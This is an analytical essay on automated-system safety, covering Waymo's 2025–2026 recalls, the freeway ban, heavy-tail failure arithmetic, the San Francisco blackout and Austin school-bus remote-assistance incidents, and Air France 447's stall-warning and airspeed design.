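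By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car briefly drove on the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock.

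California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for the May incidents. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

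The company filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents and attributed them to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Roadworks are common on freeways, however, and the explanation leaves unclear whether the software failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on.

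### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed the fifth recall, 26E087, on the same day. The most detailed account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, and a shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times agrees on the main point. On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

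Software that responds only to what it currently detects will behave this way. In Tempe, Uber's system discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and here the car apparently lost an instruction when the person who gave it disappeared from view. A better rule would keep the car stopped until it received a release, such as a wave from the officer or the withdrawal of a bus's stop arm. That rule would have helped with the school buses too. However, a car waiting for a wave from an officer who has left will block the road until a time limit expires or a person intervenes.

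Waymo finished installing its repair on 6 November, before it filed the recall. According to AutoSpies, Waymo filed late partly because it had been discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### Recognition and response

Only the Phoenix ramp closures fit well with how engineers usually discuss rare situations, which is as a recognition problem: the system meets something it has not learned to identify and needs to be shown more examples. The Bay Area construction zones in May were at least partly a matter of priorities, and the cause of the autumn closures is unclear.

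In the cases of the school buses, the flood and the traffic officer, the software detected the relevant fact and then acted wrongly. It began to yield to the bus, detected the floodwater and followed the officer's signal. More labelled pictures of school buses would not have corrected a feature that treated a waiting car as an obstruction. The flood is a less clear case, since the software classified the water only as possibly impassable, but even with better recognition, a designer would still have to decide what the car should do when it is uncertain.

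Failures of response can be hard to eliminate because a car's priorities interact. A company can list those priorities, though it can't list everything on the road, but any two of them might conflict. If a car balances 100 priorities, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, before counting combinations of three or more. Most pairs will never matter, but the school-bus failure came from a conflict between two reasonable priorities, waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way. Waymo's explanation of the May incidents also involves a conflict between two reasonable priorities, avoiding construction zones and avoiding other freeway hazards.

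### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman, whose timeline of the Cruise crash appeared earlier, has argued since 2018 that companies can't make automated vehicles safe enough just by driving them and fixing failures as they appear. He reasons that surprises on the road may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each kind of event is rare but there are so many kinds that together they are common.

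An invented example shows why the shape of the distribution matters. Suppose a car handles 100 kinds of event badly, and each kind occurs once every million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles. If engineers fix 90 kinds, the remaining ten together occur once every 100,000 miles, so the car handles an event badly one-tenth as often.

Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The car again meets one every 10,000 miles, and a passenger would notice no difference. But if engineers fix 1,000 kinds, which is over ten times as much work, the car meets one of the remaining 9,000 about every 11,100 miles, an improvement of about 11%.

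Koopman wants vehicles to detect when they face something unfamiliar and to stay safe while they are uncertain, because no developer will have prepared them for every case. Waymo's change to make its vehicles slow down for possible construction zones is a small example. He does not conclude that developers should stop fixing things.

A large fleet weakens the argument, but nobody has the numbers needed to say by how much. Suppose each kind of event occurs at random, on average once in M miles. After a fleet has driven m miles, the share of kinds it has not yet met is exp(−m/M). At two million miles a week, Waymo's rate in October 2025, a fleet drives about 104 million miles a year. If M is 100 million, the fleet would meet about 65% of the 10,000 kinds in its first year. If engineers perfectly corrected how the cars handle each kind as soon as it appeared, the cars would meet an uncorrected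 kind about every 28,000 miles after the first year and about every 80,000 miles after the second.

The fleet has much less of an advantage when the tail is heavier. If there are a million kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, the car again starts with one surprise every 10,000 miles. In a year, the same fleet would meet only about 1% of these kinds, and fixing them perfectly would increase the average distance between surprises to about 10,100 miles. So the dispute depends partly on how rare the typical surprise is compared with the distance a fleet drives. This is hard to measure because a fleet has no records of events it has never met.

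The recalls don't prove Koopman right, because they all concern events more common than the ones in his argument. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the school-bus defect over about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is at least one violation about every 1.2 million miles. Learner drivers study the rules for stopped school buses and road closures, and drivers in many places encounter floods every year.

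The recalls do cast doubt on the assumption that a repair eliminates the kind of event it targets. In the earlier favourable example with 100 common kinds of event, if engineers work on 90 but each repair prevents only half the failures of its kind, the car meets a surprise about every 18,000 miles instead of every 100,000. Waymo's cars passed school buses after the school-bus repair and entered closed lanes after the construction-zone repair. Either the repairs were partial, or "passing a school bus" and "entering a closed lane" each covered several kinds of event with separate causes, which would make the tail heavier than the list of recalls suggests.

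### The case for repairing as you go

Waymo responds first with its crash record, because surprises matter more when they hurt someone. In November 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Rivers reports that by September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. Human drivers also handle many rare situations badly, and they get drunk, tired and distracted. On this view, a city that kept robotaxis off its streets until they could handle every odd event would accept many ordinary crashes in the meantime.

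The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The falling rate is some evidence that surprises are not getting harder to control as the fleet expands.

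The comparison has limits. Waymo chose the benchmarks and made the calculations. The 2025 figures came out in the month when public freeway service began, so they provide very little evidence about freeways. Deaths are also too rare for a reliable comparison. American drivers as a whole are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars had probably covered about 240 million miles by November 2026, so human drivers would be expected to be involved in around three deaths over that distance. A difference between three and one, or three and five, could easily be luck. Crashes with injuries are far more common, and a reduction of around 90% in those is too large to dismiss as luck.

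The company also points out that its cars keep their general ability to avoid collisions when they misjudge a situation. In the school-bus filing, it stated that the sensors and the software for detecting people "remained fully functional" while a car was passing a bus, and that no collision had occurred. This is a valid response to Koopman's arithmetic, which counts surprises rather than injuries, because a car can break a traffic law or completely misunderstand a scene without hitting anyone. But a few harmless incidents are weak evidence, and the car that lost sight of the traffic officer did have a collision. At the 95% confidence level used earlier for test drives, eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident.

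Another advantage is that one update can correct a whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns to wait for a school bus doesn't pass that lesson on to every other driver. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to send out its school-bus update, and every affected car had it within 18 days. An update also doesn't fade with time or depend on anyone's mood. But cars with identical software tend to make identical mistakes. Seven Waymo cars drove into Bay Area construction lanes on one day in May. A faulty update can also spread a new defect through the fleet, as the August 2025 release did.

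The most ambitious reply is that newer models will not need a repair for each situation because they can reason about scenes that are new to them. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's general-purpose Gemini. EMMA plans a path from camera images and can write out its reasoning first. The hope is that a model trained on a large share of the world's text and pictures already has information about floods, parades and police officers that no driving log contains. The researchers acknowledged that EMMA could process only a few images at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computing power. In December 2025, Waymo said that its driving system included a model trained with Gemini to interpret rare scenes. One of its examples was a vehicle on fire, where the next lane may be clear but a sensible driver would take another route.

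If this works, it undermines the basis of the heavy-tail argument. The calculation with 10,000 kinds of situation assumes that engineers fix them one by one. A model that learned to handle 9,000 of them together, because they all depend on understanding what people and objects are doing, would meet a surprise only once every 100,000 miles. General-purpose models have also improved so quickly that the weaknesses of a 2024 research model are a poor reason to dismiss the idea.

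There is less evidence on whether it works on the road. Waymo's 2026 fleet kept entering closed lanes, which such a model's general knowledge easily covers, but the company has not published how much the model influenced those cars. A convincing test would withhold whole categories of event during development and measure how the car handled them later, or check whether fixing one kind of failure reduced others that nobody had worked on.

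Better understanding of a scene would also help less with failures of response. In the school-bus filing, Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed" so that it would stop impeding the other vehicle. That reasoning followed from the software's priorities. A more capable model might have identified the conclusion as absurd, but only with the right priorities.

### Who counts as an edge case

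Shortly before the freeway launch, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described the Atlanta school-bus incident as an "edge case", according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. That is a fair description per mile, since robotaxis drive few of their miles past buses that are letting children off, but a child who takes the bus gets off one twice every school day.

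Eric Meyer and Sara Wachter-Boettcher criticised the term "edge case" in their book *Design for Real Life* (2016). Meyer's six-year-old daughter had died in 2014. That December, Facebook invited him to share an automatically generated review of his year, which showed her photograph surrounded by drawings of people dancing at a party. The designers had imagined a user who had had a good year. Meyer and Wachter-Boettcher argue that calling other users edge cases marks the limit of whom a team has decided to care about. They propose the term "stress cases" instead. A team would start with a user who is grieving, frightened or in a hurry and check whether the design still works, as an engineer tests a bridge under a heavy load.

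A team can put off an edge case until after the launch without explaining why. Calling the case a stress test changes that default, because if the design fails, someone has to decide whether to release it with a known weakness. The new term doesn't give the team more time or money, and somebody still has to choose which cases to work on first.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, tested machine learning models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She used a recording of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. All the models would have driven on and run her friend over. The developers explained that the models were immature and had not yet been trained on enough examples of people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus tested them again after more training, they produced the same result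 with greater confidence. She supposes that the models had learned from the additional examples how wheelchairs usually move, and so predicted that her friend would go the other way.

This is one person's account of unnamed models from some years ago, and current systems may do better. But the mechanism she suggests is plausible, and it is a more dangerous form of the problem with the fleet that collects no data on trams. The new data reduced the models' uncertainty about wheelchairs in general and made them more confident in their wrong predictions about her friend. Treviranus proposes limiting the number of similar examples from the middle of the distribution, so that a model has to learn from the more varied examples at the edges. She accepts that such a model takes longer to train.

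Average crash rates can't reveal this kind of harm. Suppose that robotaxis injure most pedestrians 92% less often than human drivers do, but injure one pedestrian in 10,000, who moves in an unusual way, ten times as often. The overall reduction would be 91.9%, and a company could publish that figure honestly without knowing that the group existed. The averages still matter, and some disabled people benefit greatly from robotaxis, including blind people who can't drive. But a large benefit to most people doesn't settle how much risk a company may impose on a small group.

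The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, when children were travelling to and from school. Passengers would have lost the service for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo refused to suspend service because of the school buses, saying its software update had made the cars safe enough, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported in December. The company later accepted comparable restrictions for floods and, on its own initiative, for freeways in several states. The January incident in Austin that NTSB is investigating took place at 7:55 in the morning, during the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid.

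## When the car asks a remote person: the San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus

Waymo's cars have nobody on board who could take over, but they can send a question to a person in an office. Engineers call this remote assistance. The person gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. Remote assistance went wrong during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when answers came too slowly and cars stood waiting at intersections. It went wrong again in Austin three weeks later, when a car acted on a wrong answer.

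### From question to answer

When a Waymo car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, the car slows or stops if necessary and sends a question. Waymo's system routes it to an available worker certified for that type of request. The worker looks at the scene and replies, and the car uses or rejects the reply. The worker then returns to a shared pool to wait for a question from another car. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

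According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the workers do not watch cars continuously, and about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. About half of them were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A signal typically takes a quarter of a second or less to travel one way, so distance adds little to the wait, though a shortage of free workers can add far more.

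Designers also have to decide what the car does while it waits for an answer. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora replied that its driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo replied that its cars keep making their own decisions during a request and settle the vast majority of questions before a worker answers. A late answer to one of those questions does no harm. But Waymo's cars did wait for answers to some questions, including one that arose at traffic lights without power.

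### The evening of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's cars follow the same rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first requested confirmation from a remote person. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

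According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots.

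Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts stops rather than cars. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo says some stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation requests.

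The city documented the harm in more detail. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm that met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At about the same time, another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading for a burning building. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

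SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. Most came in between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because a company can stop taking bookings immediately but needs hours to clear its cars off the streets. The agency acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. The surge in requests does not explain every incident either, because firefighters found a Waymo car in the way when they reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge began.

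Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account that cars unsure about a dark intersection stopped and waited for confirmation, as designed.

### How cautious cars fail together

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each sends a question once every 400 minutes of driving on average, so that 2.5 questions arrive per minute. Twenty workers who each answer one question a minute could handle eight times that many. If the cars send questions for unrelated reasons, the chance of more than 20 arriving in the same minute is below one in a trillion. A manager seeing these figures might well cut the number of workers.

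Now the lights go out, and each car sends a question once every 40 minutes of driving. Questions arrive at 25 a minute, but the workers can answer only 20, so the number of stopped cars starts to grow by about five a minute. The growth slows because stopped cars meet no new signals and send no new questions. The number levels off when the cars still driving send 20 questions a minute, which happens at 800 cars (800 / 40 = 20). The other 200 are stopped, and since the workers release 20 a minute, each waits about 10 minutes.

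More generally, when the workers cannot keep up, the wait settles at

W = N/C − T

where N is the number of cars, C the number of answers the workers can give per minute, and T the minutes of driving between one car's questions. Here that is 1,000/20 − 40 = 10. If the cars met doubtful signals every 10 minutes instead, the wait would be 40 minutes and 800 of the 1,000 cars would be standing still.

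The line also builds quickly. After t minutes, roughly 200 × (1 − exp(−t/40)) cars are stopped. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after its surge began, and by then this imaginary fleet would have about 150 cars stopped.

Delays on real streets can be worse than the formula predicts, because a stopped car can hold up others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from that night showed some robotaxis blocking others. Answering a blocked car's question doesn't help until the car in front of it has moved. Smith suspected that companies in the industry were poor at sorting and assigning requests when there were more than their staff could handle, which would make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Waymo later told the city that it had set up a form of triage.

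Testing a single car would not have revealed the problem. At one dark signal on an ordinary day, the car stops, requests help, gets a response within seconds and crosses safely. Waymo's reply to Markey says the company plans staffing from records of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. These records are a good guide when cars become uncertain for separate reasons, but a blackout makes hundreds uncertain for the same reason.

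### A wrong "No" in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went by on the car's right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

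Waymo had notified NHTSA of its school-bus recall a month earlier, and this car did stop. The remote worker, whose job was to catch the software's errors, made the mistake. The NTSB has not said what the worker could see. One of the passing vehicles may have hidden part of the bus, or the worker may have glanced at the picture while the flashing lights were dark. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, raises the possibility that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. But a typical delay of 150 milliseconds from Michigan would hardly matter, because the bus stood there loading throughout. The report also criticises Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, but that cannot explain this mistake.

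The wording of the question is a more likely cause. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A worker might answer "No" because the vehicle is another kind of bus, because the lights are off, or because the lights aren't visible in the picture. In the last case the worker doesn't know whether the signals are on, and the car should stay stopped. If the screen offered only "yes" and "no", a worker with a poor view had no accurate answer to give. A "can't tell" button would take little work to add.

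The prompt also didn't show what depended on the answer. The worker was describing a scene, and the software treated the description as permission to drive. Asking "Should the car stay stopped?" would have made the consequence clear, but it would also have given the worker a driving decision, which Waymo says it wants to avoid. Showing the consequence next to the original question might be enough.

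Working conditions could have contributed. Waymo measures its remote staff on correctness and handling time, and a worker under time pressure may take only one quick look. If most such prompts concern vehicles that turn out not to be loading children, workers will get used to answering "No". Four drivers had also just passed the bus, which might have suggested that there was no reason to stop. None of this is established, and the NTSB is still investigating.

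### Should one answer release the car?

The design has to allow for some wrong answers from remote workers. Suppose the probability that the car faces a loading school bus is 90% based on its sensors, and that workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time in either direction. Before the worker answers, the odds are 9 to 1 that the bus is loading. A "No" multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, reducing them to about 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 16%.

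The braking rule from the discussion of Tempe also applies here. If driving past a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. At 16%, it should stay where it is, even though the worker said "No". If a second worker also said "No", and the two workers err independently, the probability would fall to about 0.4% and the car could go. If both were looking at the same picture with the lights hidden, the second answer would barely lower the probability.

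Waymo and the other companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but according to the report on his inquiry, the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The claim may be true of only some advice. When a worker suggests a path around an obstacle, the car can check it against its sensors and reject it if a cyclist is coming. The car is much less able to check an answer about what an object is, because the software sent the question when it could not answer it on its own. The road past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong with driving on.

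A simpler rule could provide most of the benefit. The car would immediately accept any answer that makes it more cautious, but would need further evidence before acting on one that makes it less cautious. At a school bus, getting that evidence takes little time, because the bus soon withdraws its stop arms, which shows that the car may pass.

### Fewer questions, more staff or a safer default

The lessons of the San Francisco and Austin cases conflict. Second opinions would make answers more reliable, but they take up workers' time, and in San Francisco there was already too little of it.

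Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there can classify a signal as dark with more confidence and send fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the invented fleet, cutting the rate from one request every 40 minutes to one every 60 would reduce the average wait from ten minutes to a few seconds. A lower request rate also keeps helping as the fleet grows, whereas relying on extra staff would mean adding more as the fleet grew.

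A blackout marker helps only in an event that somebody anticipated. It does nothing for smoke, an earthquake or a failed phone network. It also removes some of the checks by remote workers that Waymo once considered worth having. Waymo is right to drop those checks if workers almost always confirmed that a car could cross, but dropping them adds risk if workers often told the car to wait. Waymo hasn't published how often workers gave either answer. It also hasn't said how many of the 7,000 successful crossings had a worker's confirmation, so those crossings can't show how well the cars would do without one.

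Some information from outside the car would also help in Austin. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have used school bus positions from online tracking apps to avoid the buses. Data showing a scheduled bus at that spot would have been a good reason for the car not to rely on the "No".

Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, argued at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that Waymo should be able to expand to a much larger workforce in emergencies, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Unlike a blackout marker, staff can deal with events that nobody foresaw. Ten extra workers would be enough in the milder version of the invented blackout. In the severe version, where each car sends a question every 10 minutes, the fleet would need about 100 workers, but only two or three of them would be busy at any moment on an ordinary day. No company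 will pay for that permanently, so the operator would have to train people with other jobs and call on them in emergencies, when they would be out of practice.

Reducing the number of cars can be cheaper. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Taking 300 of the 1,000 hypothetical cars off the road early would bring requests down to 17.5 a minute, which the workers could handle. Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept the service running for almost three more hours. Its staff said at the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

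The strongest protection is a default that does not depend on anyone answering. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it has not reached safety by itself. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses its connection can drive on and find somewhere to pull over. A car could do the same when the connection works but nobody replies. After 30 seconds, say, a car at a dark signal could proceed under the four-way-stop rule if its sensors showed a clear gap, or otherwise turn off the road and park.

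This would let a car in San Francisco proceed if nobody answered, while in Austin even an explicit "No" should not have been enough to let a car proceed. Waiting for a school bus delays the car by a minute and protects children, but a car waiting at a dark intersection can block an ambulance, and waiting won't settle its question because the lights may stay off for days. Designers therefore need to set the default separately for each question the car can send. Parking is an imperfect solution too, because kerbs fill up and hundreds of parked robotaxis would still need collecting.

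### What officials have asked about staffing

Waymo has resisted publishing the figures that would show how close it runs to its limits. At the March hearing it apologised for the disruption but declined to say what its ratio of remote workers to cars was, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity. It had also claimed at first that the number of stops, 1,593, was confidential, but later released it voluntarily.

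The Public Utilities Commission asked companies how long it should reasonably take a passenger to reach customer support, and whether they should have to report that time. Waymo opposed both a standard and a reporting requirement, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve. SFMTA asked the commission for emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where and for how long cars stop. The agency had reason to doubt that voluntary cooperation would be enough, because during an emergency in June 2025 the city's 911 dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

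Markey's inquiry asked the seven companies how often people assist their vehicles, and all of them refused to say. The rate seems more important for judging remote-assistance capacity than for judging how autonomous the cars are, which is the report's main use of it. A car that often sends harmless questions may drive better than one that never does. If each answer takes 30 seconds of a worker's time, Waymo's 70 workers can give 140 answers a minute, enough for 3,000 cars to send one question each every 21 minutes. The true limit is lower because not every worker can handle every type of request. Without the usual rate of questions, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a busy Saturday uses 5% of that capacity or 80%.

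Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* reports that he is also working on legislation to regulate it. Waymo's cars came under renewed scrutiny in San Francisco after traffic jams on 4 July 2026 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). That month a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

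## Air France 447: control handed to pilots without an explanation

The automation on Air France flight 447 handed all the flying to two copilots, at night over the Atlantic, without displaying a reason, whereas a Waymo car keeps steering itself after it sends a question to a remote worker. The Airbus A330 had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected, killing everyone. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation authority, reconstructs those minutes from the flight recorders, which a search team recovered from the seabed in 2011.

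### Ice in the speed sensors

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that point into the airflow. A probe measures the total pressure, Pt, which rises with speed. Computers compare it with the static pressure of the surrounding air, Ps. Below the speed of sound, the two are related by

Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

where M is the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. Flight 447 was cruising at about M = 0.8, which gives a ratio of 1.52. High clouds can contain so many ice crystals that a probe's heater can't melt them fast enough, and they build up inside the tube. Pt then falls towards Ps, and the computed speed falls towards zero although the aircraft is flying as fast as before. In an example from the BEA, a blockage lowers the displayed speed from 272 to 97 knots. It also lowers the displayed altitude by about 300 feet, because the computers use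 the Mach number to correct the altitude reading. Blockages like this usually clear within a minute or two.

The A330 has three probes so that two good ones can outvote a bad one. Its flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds and discard any speed that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject those as well. Voting protects against a fault in one probe, but on Flight 447 all three iced over in the cloud.

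The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat was the flying pilot, and the more experienced copilot on the left was monitoring. A gust rolled the aircraft to the right just as the flying pilot took over. He moved his sidestick sharply from side to side to level the wings and also pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

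A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, passes a critical value and lift starts to decrease. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. When the stall warning sounded, the pilot at the controls applied full thrust but kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell, soon at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either.

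### Consequences without a cause

| Time after disconnection | What the computers had detected | What the pilots could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sharp falls in measured speed | An alarm and a message that the autopilot was off |
| 3 to 5 seconds | Too few valid speeds to control thrust or compute guidance | Messages about lost functions; the guidance bars vanished |
| 5 to 8 seconds | Angle of attack above the stall threshold | Two fragments of a stall warning, each under a second long |
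| From 12 seconds | Enough valid speeds to compute guidance, on and off | The guidance bars returned several times, later in a new mode |
| 46 seconds | Angle of attack above the stall threshold | A continuous stall warning, but no stall marker on the speed display |
| From 1 minute 40 seconds | Measured speeds too low for valid angle-of-attack data | The stall warning stopped, then restarted ten times |

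The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect ice in several probes by looking for a fall in measured speed of more than 30 knots in one second. It worked as intended, triggering as the autopilot disconnected and switching the controls from "normal law", in which the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall however hard a pilot pulls, to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. The aircraft also sent a maintenance message to the ground that named the Pitot probes.

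The cockpit's central message screen listed what the aircraft had lost, including the autopilot, automatic thrust and some protections, but no message showed that rejected speed measurements were the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could have led the pilots to think the main danger was flying too fast. The flying pilot may well have believed this, since he later cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

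Both pilots noticed within seconds that their speed readings were wrong. They did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to switch off the automatic systems and hold a known thrust and pitch angle (how far the nose points up). Both had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise took place at low altitude, produced no messages and came as little surprise. Over the Atlantic, the messages kept changing as the monitoring pilot tried to read them out. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously was only half met, because the autopilot's disconnection was impossible to miss but its cause was far from clear.

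### The stall warning that stopped

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a noise like a cricket's. It sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on the Mach number. At cruising speed the threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle, and at low speed the threshold is much higher. Bad speed data interfered with the warning in two ways.

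The stall warning was first disrupted within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. The flying pilot's pull on the stick should have made it sound for about five seconds, but the pilots heard only two fragments. According to the BEA, all three speed probes had probably iced up, which made the computed Mach number far too low and raised the warning's angle-of-attack threshold to about 10 degrees, a limit suited to a much slower aircraft. The monitoring pilot asked "What is that?", possibly about the warning.

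The second interference came after the aircraft had stalled. The sensors that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This sensibly prevents false alarms when an aircraft is moving slowly on the ground. But flight 447 was falling with an angle of attack of about 40 degrees, and air no longer flowed straight into its airspeed probes, so the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. The stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. By then the aircraft was much deeper in the stall than when the warning had started.

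When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell, the measured speeds rose and the data became valid again, so the stall warning came back. Raising the nose stopped it. A pilot who did not know about the 60-knot rule could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the problem. The BEA found at least two occasions on which the flying pilot apparently responded to the returning warning by pulling the nose up.

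This reversal probably didn't change the outcome. The BEA believes it was doubtless already too late to recover the aircraft, and the pilots had not responded correctly during the 54 seconds when the warning was continuous. But the reversal did make the situation much harder to understand for the captain, who entered the cockpit just before the warning stopped.

The underlying mistake was that the stall warning went silent both when the angle of attack was safe and when valid data was lost. A better rule would keep the warning on in flight until valid readings showed that the angle had fallen. The same principle would keep a Waymo car stopped after its view of a police officer is blocked. Under this rule, a broken sensor could leave a false alarm sounding for the rest of the flight, so the display would also need to show that the warning was based on old data.

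Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), two pseudonymous contributors to a pilots' forum, discussed the BEA's recommendation that Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, require a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds. One of them cited a European certification rule that requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to roughly the angle at which the warning started. He claimed that EASA had introduced the rule after the accident.

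### Guidance bars that came back

The flight director is a pair of crossed bars in the middle of each pilot's main display. A horizontal bar above the aircraft symbol means the pilot should raise the nose, and a centred cross means the aircraft is following the computed path. The computers need at least two valid speed sources to position the bars. When they no longer had two, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the bars disappeared. The autopilot and automatic thrust would stay off until a pilot pressed a button, but the bars reappeared by themselves about a second after enough speeds became valid again.

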